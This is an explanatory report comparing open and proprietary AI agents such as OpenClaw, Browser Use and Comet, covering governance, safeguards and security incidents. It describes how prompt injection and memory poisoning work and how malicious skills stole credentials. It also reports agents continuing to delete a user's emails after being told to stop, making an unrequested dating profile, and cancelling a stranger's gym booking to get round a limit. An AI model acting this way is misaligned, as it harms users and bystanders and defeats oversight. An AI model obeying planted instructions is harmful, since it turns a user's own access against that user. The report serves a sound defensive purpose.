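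Open-weight models further reduce dependence on proprietary providers, because a developer can't withdraw a model or raise its price once people have downloaded its parameters. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw, NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and a secure runtime with one command, so the whole agent can run on the owner's hardware. According to the OpenClaw announcement, Siemens, Cadence and other engineering companies are building agents on NemoClaw that cut chip verification and simulation from weeks to hours. The claim comes from a partner of NVIDIA and includes no measurements, so it's weak evidence about how well the open models perform.

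The Browser Use results described earlier are more useful. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a company that publishes the weights of its main models, came within about seven points of the leader at a sixteenth of the cost. That is good enough for many routine jobs, but on long or delicate ones the gap may mean many more failures to fix.

Few small firms could run the best open-weight models in their own offices, because these models need expensive chips and someone to look after them. Most would rent the model from a hosting company and send their data there. They would still be in a better position than with a closed model, because several hosts can offer the same weights, and a customer who dislikes one host's new prices can use the same model elsewhere. They would still depend on chip makers, and on companies such as DeepSeek and NVIDIA continuing to publish new models. An agent with a two-year-old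 model will still work, but it may be worse than the agents competitors use.

### Two foundations

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation as a fund within it. The founding companies each contributed a project. Anthropic brought MCP, Block brought goose, and OpenAI brought AGENTS.md, a file format for guiding coding agents. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg backed the fund from the start. By October 22, 2026, it had announced its tenth project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The newest four were Agent Skills from Anthropic, Open Responses from OpenAI, and two tools for agent environments from Hugging Face and Alibaba. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that the fund had 190 member organisations in May 2026.

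Members' dues fund the Agentic AI Foundation and buy influence over it. Its price list has eight Platinum memberships at $350,000 each, all taken, and each comes with a seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat. A company with fewer than 100 employees pays $10,000, or half that if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation. Universities, non-profits and public bodies can join free if approved, but they get no vote. In Cornejo's thread *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Melvin Carvalho wrote that it looked like "a pay for access model".

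This description is fair for the board, which controls the budget and approves new projects. Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, adds in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the committee reviewing proposals has one representative from each Platinum member.

The description fits less well inside the projects, which make their own technical decisions. The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserve no seats for companies. People join as individuals and keep their positions if they change employers. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the leads can propose a change to these rules, which then needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the consent of a Linux Foundation company. Large companies are still well represented. One of the leads, David Soria Parra, is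 an Anthropic engineer, and the core group includes employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. But no single company could easily turn MCP to its own advantage without its competitors' employees noticing, because the maintainers have to record their decisions and discussions where all maintainers can read them.

The OpenClaw Foundation, a separate American non-profit, depends far more on one person. Its July announcement, signed "Dave & Peter", says Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Dave Morin gave the same assurance in March, according to This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026). The foundation named ten paid staff, six of them engineers.

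| | Agentic AI Foundation | OpenClaw Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ten projects from different donors | OpenClaw and its related tools |
| Income | Membership dues | Donations and sponsorship |
| Main backers | Eight Platinum members | University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company |
| Final say on the code | Each project's maintainers | Steinberger |

The University of Michigan is OpenClaw's largest donor, though the announcement gives no amounts. Others help in kind. Red Hat, for example, has a team working on the code. It became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). OpenAI has an unusual mix of roles. It is a major donor, supports the project's use of models, and employs Steinberger, who also leads a team there working on shared product improvements. It also sells dots, which do much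 the same job as OpenClaw.

There is little sign so far that OpenAI has used this position against its competitors. OpenClaw still works with Claude subscriptions and models from other competitors, such as Meta. OpenAI has also promised to support OpenClaw as an open and independent project. But the announcement mentions no board seats for outsiders and no vote for users or donors, so the project's independence seems to rest mainly on that promise and on Steinberger's judgement.

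### What the right to copy protects

If Steinberger left or OpenAI lost interest, OpenClaw's MIT licence would let another group immediately continue developing it from the last open version. MCP's Apache licence gives its users the same protection. MCP's contributors also keep the copyright in their work, so the foundation doesn't own all the code and can't simply take it private.

However, the licence covers only the code. Between April 3 and April 5, 2026, Claude subscribers lost the cheap access that had made OpenClaw attractive, even though its code remained free. A copied project also starts without the original's name, its online skill library, its donated servers and the people who know how it works. Its users may also be split between versions, as AutoGen's were.

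Small pieces of code are easier to reuse than a whole project, and Alibaba has reused parts of Browser Use. Taking over all of OpenClaw would be harder, because a single release has hundreds of contributors and there is a steady stream of automated pull requests to review. Microsoft, Tencent or Red Hat could afford to do it, which gives the foundation a good reason to treat them well. A freelancer has the same legal right to take over the code, but would probably have to wait for one of those companies to do it.

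## What safeguards come with open tools and with proprietary products?

Agents from the largest AI companies usually come with some safeguards on by default, such as a pause before a purchase. Open tools more often provide components for safeguards and leave the user to set them up. But companies with closed-source products don't always add safeguards or disclose them. At the end of 2025, researchers found no published safety test results for Perplexity's closed-source browser, Comet, or for the open-source tool Browser Use.

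### What the AI Agent Index measured

That finding comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, the survey in which 23 of 30 agents were fully closed and seven had an open framework or harness. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to how a user could stop it, and a second person checked every entry. They used only information public on December 31, 2025. They tried some of the agents' interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of them sent anything substantial.

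Eight of the fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, the results of those evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields, or 56%. In the other 37 fields, about 8% of the entries were blank. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), had already found that developers published a lot about what their agents could do and much less about safety.

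The 56% is a rough measure because the eight fields cover different kinds of information. A benchmark score describes what an agent can do, and a blank under known incidents may be good news. Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight fields, had a cyber-espionage campaign among its known incidents. Nine agents had published benchmark scores and eight had known incidents, so those two fields could account for as many as 43 of the 135 blanks. Without them, at least half of the remaining entries would still be blank. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests.

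Gaps in safety information are only loosely related to whether an agent's code is open or closed. Large AI companies gave the fullest information for both kinds. Only four agents had their own system card, a formal report on a system's risks and how the developer tested for them. One was OpenAI's Codex, which has an open harness. Manus, a closed agent, had information in just one safety field.

### Three agents compared

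The Index's entries for Browser Use, ChatGPT agent and Comet show how much the safeguards varied.

| Field | Browser Use | ChatGPT agent | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Open harness | Closed | Closed |
| Approval before actions | None | For some, such as checkout | Not applicable |
| User can stop the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guardrails | None found | Training against prompt injection and harmful tasks | Defences against prompt injection |
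| Sandbox | Recommended, not required | OpenAI's virtual computer | None found |
| Risks evaluated | None found | Several, including misuse, hacking and biological risks | Prompt injection |
| Safety test results | None found | In the system card | None found |
| Outside testing | None found | Biological risks | None found |
| Channel for reporting flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known incidents or flaws | None found | None found | Yes |

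ChatGPT agent had information in seven of the eight safety fields, Comet in four and Browser Use in two. These counts include benchmarks, which the table leaves out.

OpenAI also required users to watch the agent during some sensitive tasks. Its outside testers, from SecureBio, examined whether the agent could help someone cause biological harm. Those tests are important for public safety, but they reveal very little about whether a malicious restaurant review could take over an agent booking a table. OpenAI tested for this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, using its own private data.

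The AI Agent Index rates Browser Use at the highest of five levels of autonomy. At the time of the review, a user could stop the agent at any point, but the researchers saw no built-in way to correct it during a task. Because the code is open, a developer could add an approval step.

Comet is harder to classify. The Index paper says Comet carried on without approval once it had started, but the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry says only that the researchers hadn't come across a case in which it asked for approval.

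### What a blank can hide

In the Index, "None" means that the researchers confirmed something was absent, while "None found" means they found no public information about it. Browser Use's missing approval step is marked "None". Most of its other gaps are marked "None found", and at least two of those entries were wrong.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), a public record of a software flaw, shows that by May 2025, more than seven months before the Index's cutoff, the Browser Use library already had its list of approved domains and researchers had found a way around it. Browser Use's *Safety* page describes a similar option for the company's hosted service. The Index's researchers may have left out both restrictions because they are optional, but users can still turn them on.

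The blank entry for outside testing of Comet was also misleading. Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser before launch, and testing was under way in April 2025. The firm found ways to make the assistant leak a user's private emails, and Perplexity's security lead says the work helped the company close these gaps before launch. But Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) did not appear until February 20, 2026, the day Cambridge announced the Index. Until then, someone choosing a browser couldn't have known about the audit or judged how thorough it was.

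Documentation can also make a safeguard look better than it is. A developer who read about Browser Use's domain list in early 2025 would have had no reason to suspect it could fail. The Index is good evidence of what buyers could find out, but it is much weaker support for judging which agent was safest to use.

### What has changed since

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, the best-documented of the three. Its test results don't automatically apply to ChatGPT Work or dots, which use newer models and do more. However, dots still need the user's approval before they pay for anything.

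Browser Use has added the most safeguards, mainly to its paid hosting. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes two ways for a company to protect itself from an agent that can run any code it writes. The company can sandbox only the dangerous tool, such as the code interpreter, or it can sandbox the whole agent. Browser Use started with the first approach and moved to the second.

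Each hosted agent now runs in its own small virtual machine, which contains none of the company's passwords or model keys. To call a model, the agent sends its request to a separate program, the control plane, which checks that the session is still active, adds the real key, enforces a spending limit and forwards the request. About six months later, Cundric reported in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that the company had moved the machines to an Amazon service for running agents and kept the same design.

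Cundric's rule is that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing". The design comes close to meeting this rule for Browser Use's own keys, but not for the customer's accounts. The agent's browser may be signed in to the customer's email, and isolating the agent's machine does not limit what the agent does in that account.

People can step in while a hosted agent is working, for example to enter card details, but the developer has to program the pause. The example program in Browser Use's *Human in the loop* runs one task, waits for a person to press Enter, and then runs a second task. For a restaurant booking, the first task would be to find a table and stop, and the second would be to press "Reserve" once the customer agrees. But the pause doesn't prevent the agent from pressing "Reserve" during the first task. The session also closes after 15 minutes without activity, so a customer who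 replies the next morning may have to start again.

Browser Use's hosted service has a stronger safeguard for passwords. Its newest API lets developers tie each password to particular sites. The service checks the exact part of the page that will receive the password, so approving a shop doesn't approve another company's payment form embedded in the shop's page. A fake login page at another address shouldn't receive the password even if it fools the model. However, tying passwords to sites doesn't restrict which sites the agent may visit, and the agent may be able to read a password after typing it.

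### Where each safeguard sits

Whether a safeguard survives a change of model, code or host depends on which layer contains it.

| Layer | Example | If the user changes the model | If the user edits the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training to ignore planted instructions | Depends on the new model's training | Stays, though new prompts or tools may weaken it |
| Harness | Approval before payment | Stays | May disappear |
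| Hosting service | Isolated machine, spending limit | Stays if the host is the same | Stays if enforced outside the harness |
| User's configuration | List of approved sites | Stays | Works only if the new code still checks it |

A downloaded model may be easier to trick than the Claude model it replaces, and the only way to find out is to test it in the same harness. Staufer said that many developers focus on the model's safety and publish little about the agent built on it, although planning, tools and memory also affect what the agent does.

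A separate model can check for attacks, and this check can stay in place when the main model changes. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two such checks in its browser extension. One scans incoming content for prompt injection, and the other reviews each action before Claude takes it. If either detects a risk, the extension blocks the action or asks the user. Anthropic warns that "the risk is not zero". Someone who uses Claude through OpenClaw gets the model's training but may not get the extension's checks.

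Developers can add an attack detector to an open harness. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) cites a test in which a detector reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4 agent from about 25% to 8%. The model and the attacks are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the detector's failure to stop about a third of the attacks that succeeded without it.

Rules written in ordinary code are more predictable than a detector, but rules with similar names may cover different things. agent-browser, the command-line tool, can apply its list of approved domains to background requests and live connections as well as to the pages an agent opens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers using its Nova Act kit write a check on each page's address. Nova Act runs that check after the agent has observed the page, so it can stop the next step but not the visit. The kit also keeps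 the agent away from the user's files unless the developer allows access.

Developers can also rent some safeguards without buying a finished agent. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) announced tools that let people watch an agent in one of the company's hosted browsers, take over when it gets stuck and review the session afterwards. These tools could help a small firm find out why an agent booked the wrong table, for example. A recording won't prevent the mistake, though, and it creates another copy of whatever was on the screen.

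The most durable limits are set outside the agent. If a restaurant gives its agent a login that can view bookings but not cancel them, the booking service enforces that restriction whatever model or harness the restaurant uses. An approval step in an MIT-licensed harness is less durable, because a company could remove it before selling a product built on the code. Its customers would then depend on whatever safeguards the company kept.

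### Does openness or central control make agents safer?

Defenders of open tools argue that anyone can inspect the code, so outsiders can find faults and users don't have to rely on a company's assurances. For example, *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* covers several browsing agents, most of them proprietary, but examines Browser Use in detail because the researchers could read its code. This is how they found the fault in the domain list. They also concluded that the open version was not ready for production "as-is" because it lacked important defences and the monitoring an operator would need.

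The researchers expected similar weaknesses in closed agents with similar designs, which is plausible, but they couldn't check the closed code. Even with open code, there was disagreement about how serious the fault in the domain list was. The researchers rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while the official rating, reproduced in *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, was medium, at 4.0.

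Inspecting the code works best for ordinary software faults of this kind. It is much less useful for prompt injection, because the harness's code doesn't show how a model will respond to a hostile page. Finding that out requires testing, which is also possible with a closed product. Perplexity invited Trail of Bits to test Comet, and the firm found weaknesses. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, later found more.

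Finding a fault also doesn't repair the copies already in use. The domain fault affected versions of Browser Use before 0.1.45, and each user had to install a newer one. Developers who follow Zunic's advice to pin the exact version of the library don't get security fixes until they choose to update. The unpatched vulnerabilities that Boysel counted in open agent projects suggest that many warnings go unanswered. New warnings continue to appear, such as OSV's *CVE-2026-82637* (2026), which records a fault in Browser Use's separate web interface.

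Central control is a clear advantage for safeguards. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once and may notice an attack on one customer in time to protect others. It can also give beginners the same defaults as experts. OpenAI controlled both the model and the harness of ChatGPT agent and could see how people used it, so it could make the safeguards in each layer work together. Staufer and colleagues point out that most chat agent developers can't do this because they depend on another company's model.

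That monitoring requires the company to see what its users are doing, which is a serious drawback for anyone with confidential records. A central update can also introduce a fault for every user at once, and subscribers can't keep the old version.

Companies don't always add the safeguards they could. Perplexity could have put an approval step before every consequential action in Comet, but Staufer and colleagues found no approval step. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the Index offered guardrails for customers to set up but described no sandbox. Customers of these seven have to set up safeguards much as users of an open library do, but they can't read the code.

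An agent from a company that publishes its safety tests is probably safer for people who won't review code or install updates promptly. A firm with competent security staff may do better with an open harness that runs on an isolated machine and uses accounts with limited permissions. The firm can test the harness with its chosen model, read the code that checks each site or payment, and repeat the tests before accepting an update.

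## What has gone wrong when people ran open agents themselves?

OpenClaw is the best-documented case, because it became popular before it had many safeguards and security researchers then examined it closely. Criminals have published skills that steal passwords, and some owners left their agents accessible to strangers. OpenClaw agents have also deleted emails and cancelled other people's bookings with no attacker involved. Some failures come from running the agent oneself, but others, especially prompt injection, also affect closed agents. The available figures cover flaws and malicious files, not victims, so the total harm is unknown.

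### An agent with its owner's access

OpenClaw runs under the account of the person who installs it, so without a sandbox it can open any file that person can, including the files where it keeps its own keys and login tokens. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that anyone who takes over the agent gets the same access. A flaw in OpenClaw could therefore expose someone's email, saved passwords and work files, rather than just the notes that a similar flaw in a note-taking app might expose.

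OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the standard installation as an assistant that serves one trusted person and runs commands on the host computer without asking first. The developers chose this default before version 2.0, kept it afterwards, and call it intentional. Approving every command would be tedious, and many people would soon stop reading the requests.

An agent that can change files can also change its own settings. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker who got OpenClaw to follow a planted instruction could in theory make it switch off its own security features. The paper calls this risk intrinsic to an agent that acts as its user. That is true of the default setup, but an owner can reduce the risk considerably by giving the agent its own account with few files.

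Anyone who can give the agent orders also gets the owner's access. If a restaurant owner adds OpenClaw to the staff's Slack channel, a waiter might be able to get the payroll file by asking for it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

### Installations that outsiders could reach

OpenClaw's Gateway accepts only local connections by default. Owners who want to reach it from other places may put it on a rented server or open it to the internet. If they don't also set up a login, anyone who finds the address can control the agent and use whatever it has access to. Finding an address takes little skill, because some search engines specialise in listing devices connected to the internet.

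An owner could also expose the Gateway without realising it. Some people ran a reverse proxy, a program that relays outside connections, on the same machine as the Gateway. The Gateway could then treat every visitor as a local user, because all the traffic reached it from that machine.

Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security tester, published several reports on OpenClaw's security failings, including one on exposed control servers. Steinberger introduced him as the project's security representative on February 4, 2026. The article also cites a security vendor's finding that employees at 22% of the organisations it monitored were running OpenClaw without permission, though the vendor's customers may not be typical.

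Restricting the Gateway to local connections doesn't fully solve the problem, because the user's web browser runs on the same machine as the agent and executes code from every site the user visits. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites the firm Oasis Security's finding that a malicious page could take over a local OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing, without a plugin or any deliberate action by the user.

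The Gateway now accepts connections from other machines only if the owner has set up a login. OpenClaw's *Security* lists one exception to the local-only default. OpenClaw's container images, ready-made packages that run the software in an isolated environment, are open to the network, and owners have to make sure the login works. People often choose a container for safety because it limits what the agent can reach, but this default lets more people try to connect to the agent.

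### Skills that install malware

Users looking for a new skill will probably start at ClawHub, OpenClaw's public library. In early 2026, criminals uploaded skills there with useful-sounding names and professional descriptions. They instructed users to first install another program, which was malware. The skill itself could contain only harmless-looking text.

The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported on February 1 that 341 were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and researcher Oren Yomtov confirmed each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16 it had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to just under 8%.

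Most users don't pick skills at random, so neither percentage measures their risk. About a third of the 341 skills offered cryptocurrency tools, 57 offered help with YouTube, and 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. On Macs, the main campaign installed a program that steals saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

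Even careful users could be fooled by malicious skills. Two of the skills worked as promised but also opened a back door during normal use, and a third posed as a weather tool while copying OpenClaw's stored credentials. Download counts didn't reliably indicate safety either. As a demonstration, O'Reilly published a skill with a back door and inflated its popularity, and many people then installed it.

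Other counts of bad skills measure different things. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* examines the same campaign, and other sources attribute a total of 1,184 malicious packages to the firm. That total covers the library's full upload history rather than its contents on one day. Cisco, as cited in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, so this figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the skills were malicious.

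### Why a model obeys a web page

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label the page as untrusted, and training makes the model less likely to follow instructions there, but no separate mechanism in the model prevents it from doing so. Databases have a more reliable defence, because a programmer can send a command and a customer's data separately, and the database will never run the data as a command.

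An attack begins when someone plants an instruction in something the agent is likely to read, such as an email, a document or a restaurant review. The owner then asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's messages. The model treats the planted text as part of its task and issues a tool call, which the harness carries out with the owner's access. The agent's final reply may not mention the planted instruction or the tool call.

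*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack agents in this way, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, which happened 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

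Even the lowest rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Sending the same failed email 200 times would achieve much less, because those attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers had adapted to them.

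The models in the competition are about a year old, and newer ones may resist attacks better. OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller and older models are much easier to manipulate. The competition's organisers released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. They chose the attacks for that reason, so the set doesn't show how Qwen compares overall.

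OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted. It also removes character sequences that some self-hosted models could mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. Removing these sequences fixes a specific vulnerability, but the markers still work only if the model treats the marked content as untrusted.

### How an attack gets into memory

A planted instruction becomes more dangerous if the agent saves it. OpenClaw loads some of its memory files at the start of a session, so an instruction it saved from a web page last month can return as one of its own notes. Restarting the agent or switching to another model doesn't remove the instruction.

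An attacker can also split a malicious instruction across several notes. In IMDA's example, one note contains an instruction to gather all the relevant data in one place whenever the agent prepares a financial report, and another contains an instruction to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each could pass for an ordinary office rule, but an agent that follows both sends the company's financial data to an outsider.

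*Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a related attack, in which planted text makes the agent write a malicious weather skill and give it priority over other skills. Deleting the original message would no longer help, because the agent would be following the skill file on the owner's disk.

Keeping untrusted sources out of OpenClaw's "dreaming" process should block one route for memory poisoning, but the agent can also write to its memory files during a task. IMDA's example is hypothetical, and much of the other evidence comes from experiments, so it's unclear how often criminals use memory poisoning.

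### Emails, a dating profile and a gym class

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on social media the best-known failure that didn't involve an attacker. She had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation outgrew the model's context limit. OpenClaw then replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary that left out the instruction to wait.

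The agent began deleting emails. From her phone, Yue told it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Her instruction existed only in the conversation, so it was lost when the conversation was summarized. Read-only access to her email would have prevented the deletions even after that loss.

Jack Luo, a computer science student, told reporters in February 2026 that he had discovered his agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He had set the agent up to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for agents, such as the social network Moltbook. He hadn't explicitly asked for a dating profile, and he said this one didn't represent him authentically. The agent arguably stayed within the very broad permission he had given it, which made the result harder to foresee than a broken rule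 would have been.

In August, an agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying to book a gym session for its user. TechSpot reports that the user, an Australian man, had asked for a morning session. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes the report he received from the agent, which was OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had found that the gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list, which worked and moved its user from fourth place to third.

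The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports follow-up tests by the security firm Aikido. In nine of ten runs, the same model in OpenClaw got around a seven-day limit on advance bookings, and in two runs it cancelled another member's booking. Ten runs with one model in one situation can't establish a general failure rate, but they make it unlikely that the original case was a fluke.

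The gym's software was also at fault, since any member with some technical knowledge could have done the same. A sandbox on the user's computer wouldn't have helped, because the agent did the damage through a website it was supposed to use. Making the agent ask for approval before each change might have helped, if the request made clear whose booking it was about to cancel.

### The same attack on Comet and Opera Neon

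Closed agents are also vulnerable to planted instructions. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, showed that Perplexity's Comet browser would follow instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, obtained a one-time login code from Gmail and posted both where the attacker could read them.

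That October, Brave described a similar attack on Opera Neon, a proprietary AI browser. The agent followed instructions hidden from visitors on a web page. It opened the user's Opera account page, read the email address there and passed it to the attacker. Both companies controlled their own harnesses, but that didn't prevent the attacks, which followed the same steps as an attack on OpenClaw. Both products have changed since.

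| Problem | OpenClaw | Comet and Opera Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes |
| What a hijacked agent can use | Connected accounts and, by default, the computer's files and commands | Mainly the accounts open in the browser |
| Control server left open to strangers | Possible if the owner misconfigures it | Users have no such server to configure |
| Malicious add-ons | Skills, with little vetting in early 2026 | Browser extensions, usually from a vetted store |
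| Old versions with known flaws | The owner has to update | The company can distribute updates to everyone |

Most of the differences come from who runs the agent and who checks the add-ons, not from the licence. A company that sold a closed agent with an unchecked library of add-ons could have much the same trouble. Publishing the code lets both criminals and defenders look for flaws in it.

### What 400 vulnerabilities do and don't measure

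By late April 2026, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, according to IMDA. More than 100 were rated high severity and more than 10 were rated critical, meaning they could let an outsider easily take full control. Each entry is a CVE, a public record of a known flaw. Attackers may never have used the flaw, and developers may have fixed it before the record appeared.

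The number of reported bugs also depends on how many people are looking for them. On March 19, 2026, one researcher filed eight critical bugs, each with a proposed fix. The blogger oolong-tea-2026 observes in *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* that "every one of those bugs existed yesterday too". AISLE, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, advertises itself as the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures. If AISLE had examined a less famous agent instead, OpenClaw's count would be lower, but its users would be no safer.

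Some serious risks barely appear in the count. OpenClaw's developers don't treat prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. They also exclude the default setting that lets agents read one another's conversations. These rules are reasonable for sorting bug reports, since no patch can make a model ignore every planted instruction. But a person could lose their private emails in an attack that is never counted.

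The count is also a poor basis for comparing OpenClaw with a closed agent, because a company that runs an agent on its own servers can often fix a flaw without publishing a record of it. Buyers would learn much more from the number of installations still running a vulnerable version, or from the number of confirmed thefts.

### Patches and audits

OpenClaw's developers have fixed flaws quickly, publishing more than 100 releases by April 27, 2026. Trail of Bits, the firm that had tested Comet, later audited OpenClaw under an OpenAI security programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical. The developers fixed everything that required action, and the fixes are in version 2.0 and a long-term support release.

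Several of the flaws involved permissions that OpenClaw failed to enforce correctly during a task. A restriction might not carry over when a request passed through several steps, or OpenClaw might check one resource and then act on another. A running job could keep access after its owner had withdrawn it. These faults are hard to avoid when agents hand work to one another, and they will probably recur as OpenClaw adds features.

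The absence of critical findings is encouraging after more than ten by April, but it doesn't show that security has improved, because the audit and OpenCVE's list cover different periods and use different methods. New flaws are still appearing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), published on September 26, records a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's Slack component, which failed to check whether a request was authorised.

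OpenCode, the open coding harness, has had similar trouble. In October, The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) described a flaw that let a hostile tool server run code on a Windows computer when a developer began signing in to the server. OpenCode's developers have released a patch.

### Scanning skills before people download them

On February 7, 2026, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. OpenClaw's skill library, ClawHub, began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the library from February to May and found five malicious skills still available for download.

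Two of the skills tried to install password-stealing malware through the same kind of fake prerequisite that Koi had described in February. A third hid its malicious instruction in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog had publicly reported this third skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The last two skills would be hard to catch with an ordinary virus scanner. One offered financial advice but always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice after the skill had passed its checks. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could profit from a new token.

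ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them, and on June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. Unit 42 found five such skills, compared with the hundreds found in February, which suggests that scanning and removal helped a good deal. But Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a detection rate. Unit 42 and Koi also both belong to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks, so the February and May findings are not fully independent of each other.

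### Isolation, and what version 2.0 left off

NanoClaw, a smaller open alternative to OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers as part of its basic design. This should limit a hijacked agent to the folders and services its owner has made available. The secure runtime in NVIDIA's NemoClaw has a similar purpose.

However, isolation has to cover the whole system. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a mistake in NemoClaw's network settings that let websites reach Ollama, the program running the model on the user's computer. An attacker could plant lasting instructions in the agent by changing the template Ollama used to prepare text for the model. As in the Oasis finding, a web page could reach a service meant for local use. Containers can also have flaws, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) cites a February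 OpenClaw advisory about code that could escape from one.

OpenClaw 2.0 leaves its sandbox off by default, and commands still run without approval. The Register also criticised the release because it doesn't encrypt stored passwords and keys on disk. The sandbox itself is reasonably strict. In the standard container version, code has no network connection, can't alter the underlying system and runs without administrator rights. If the owner explicitly requires the sandbox and it isn't available, the command fails instead of running on the host.

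Owners can run `openclaw security audit` to check for risky settings. That will help people who already suspect a problem, but newcomers drawn by version 2.0's easier installation may not think to run it. There are no published figures on how many users have turned on the sandbox or whether thefts have fallen since the release. In a November opinion article, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, Perry (2026) still treated the agent's broad access as an open problem.

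O'Reilly said in early 2026 that there was "no risk-free way" to use OpenClaw. He advised people who wanted to experiment to give the agent its own machine, email address and credentials, and to share information with it only as needed. These precautions would have kept Summer Yue's inbox safe, but they would also have prevented the agent from sorting it for her.

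## Does free agent tooling make deliberate misuse easier?

Free agent tooling probably makes it easier to break into computer networks. Since at least August 2026, criminals and state-backed groups have used free agent frameworks, mainly one called ARTEX, to attack more organisations in less time, mostly with familiar techniques. There is much less evidence about fraud, spam and fake accounts, and some of it concerns proprietary tools. In all these cases the agent does what its user wants and harms someone else, unlike in the accidents and hijackings that OpenClaw's owners suffered.

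### Marginal risk, for models and for harnesses

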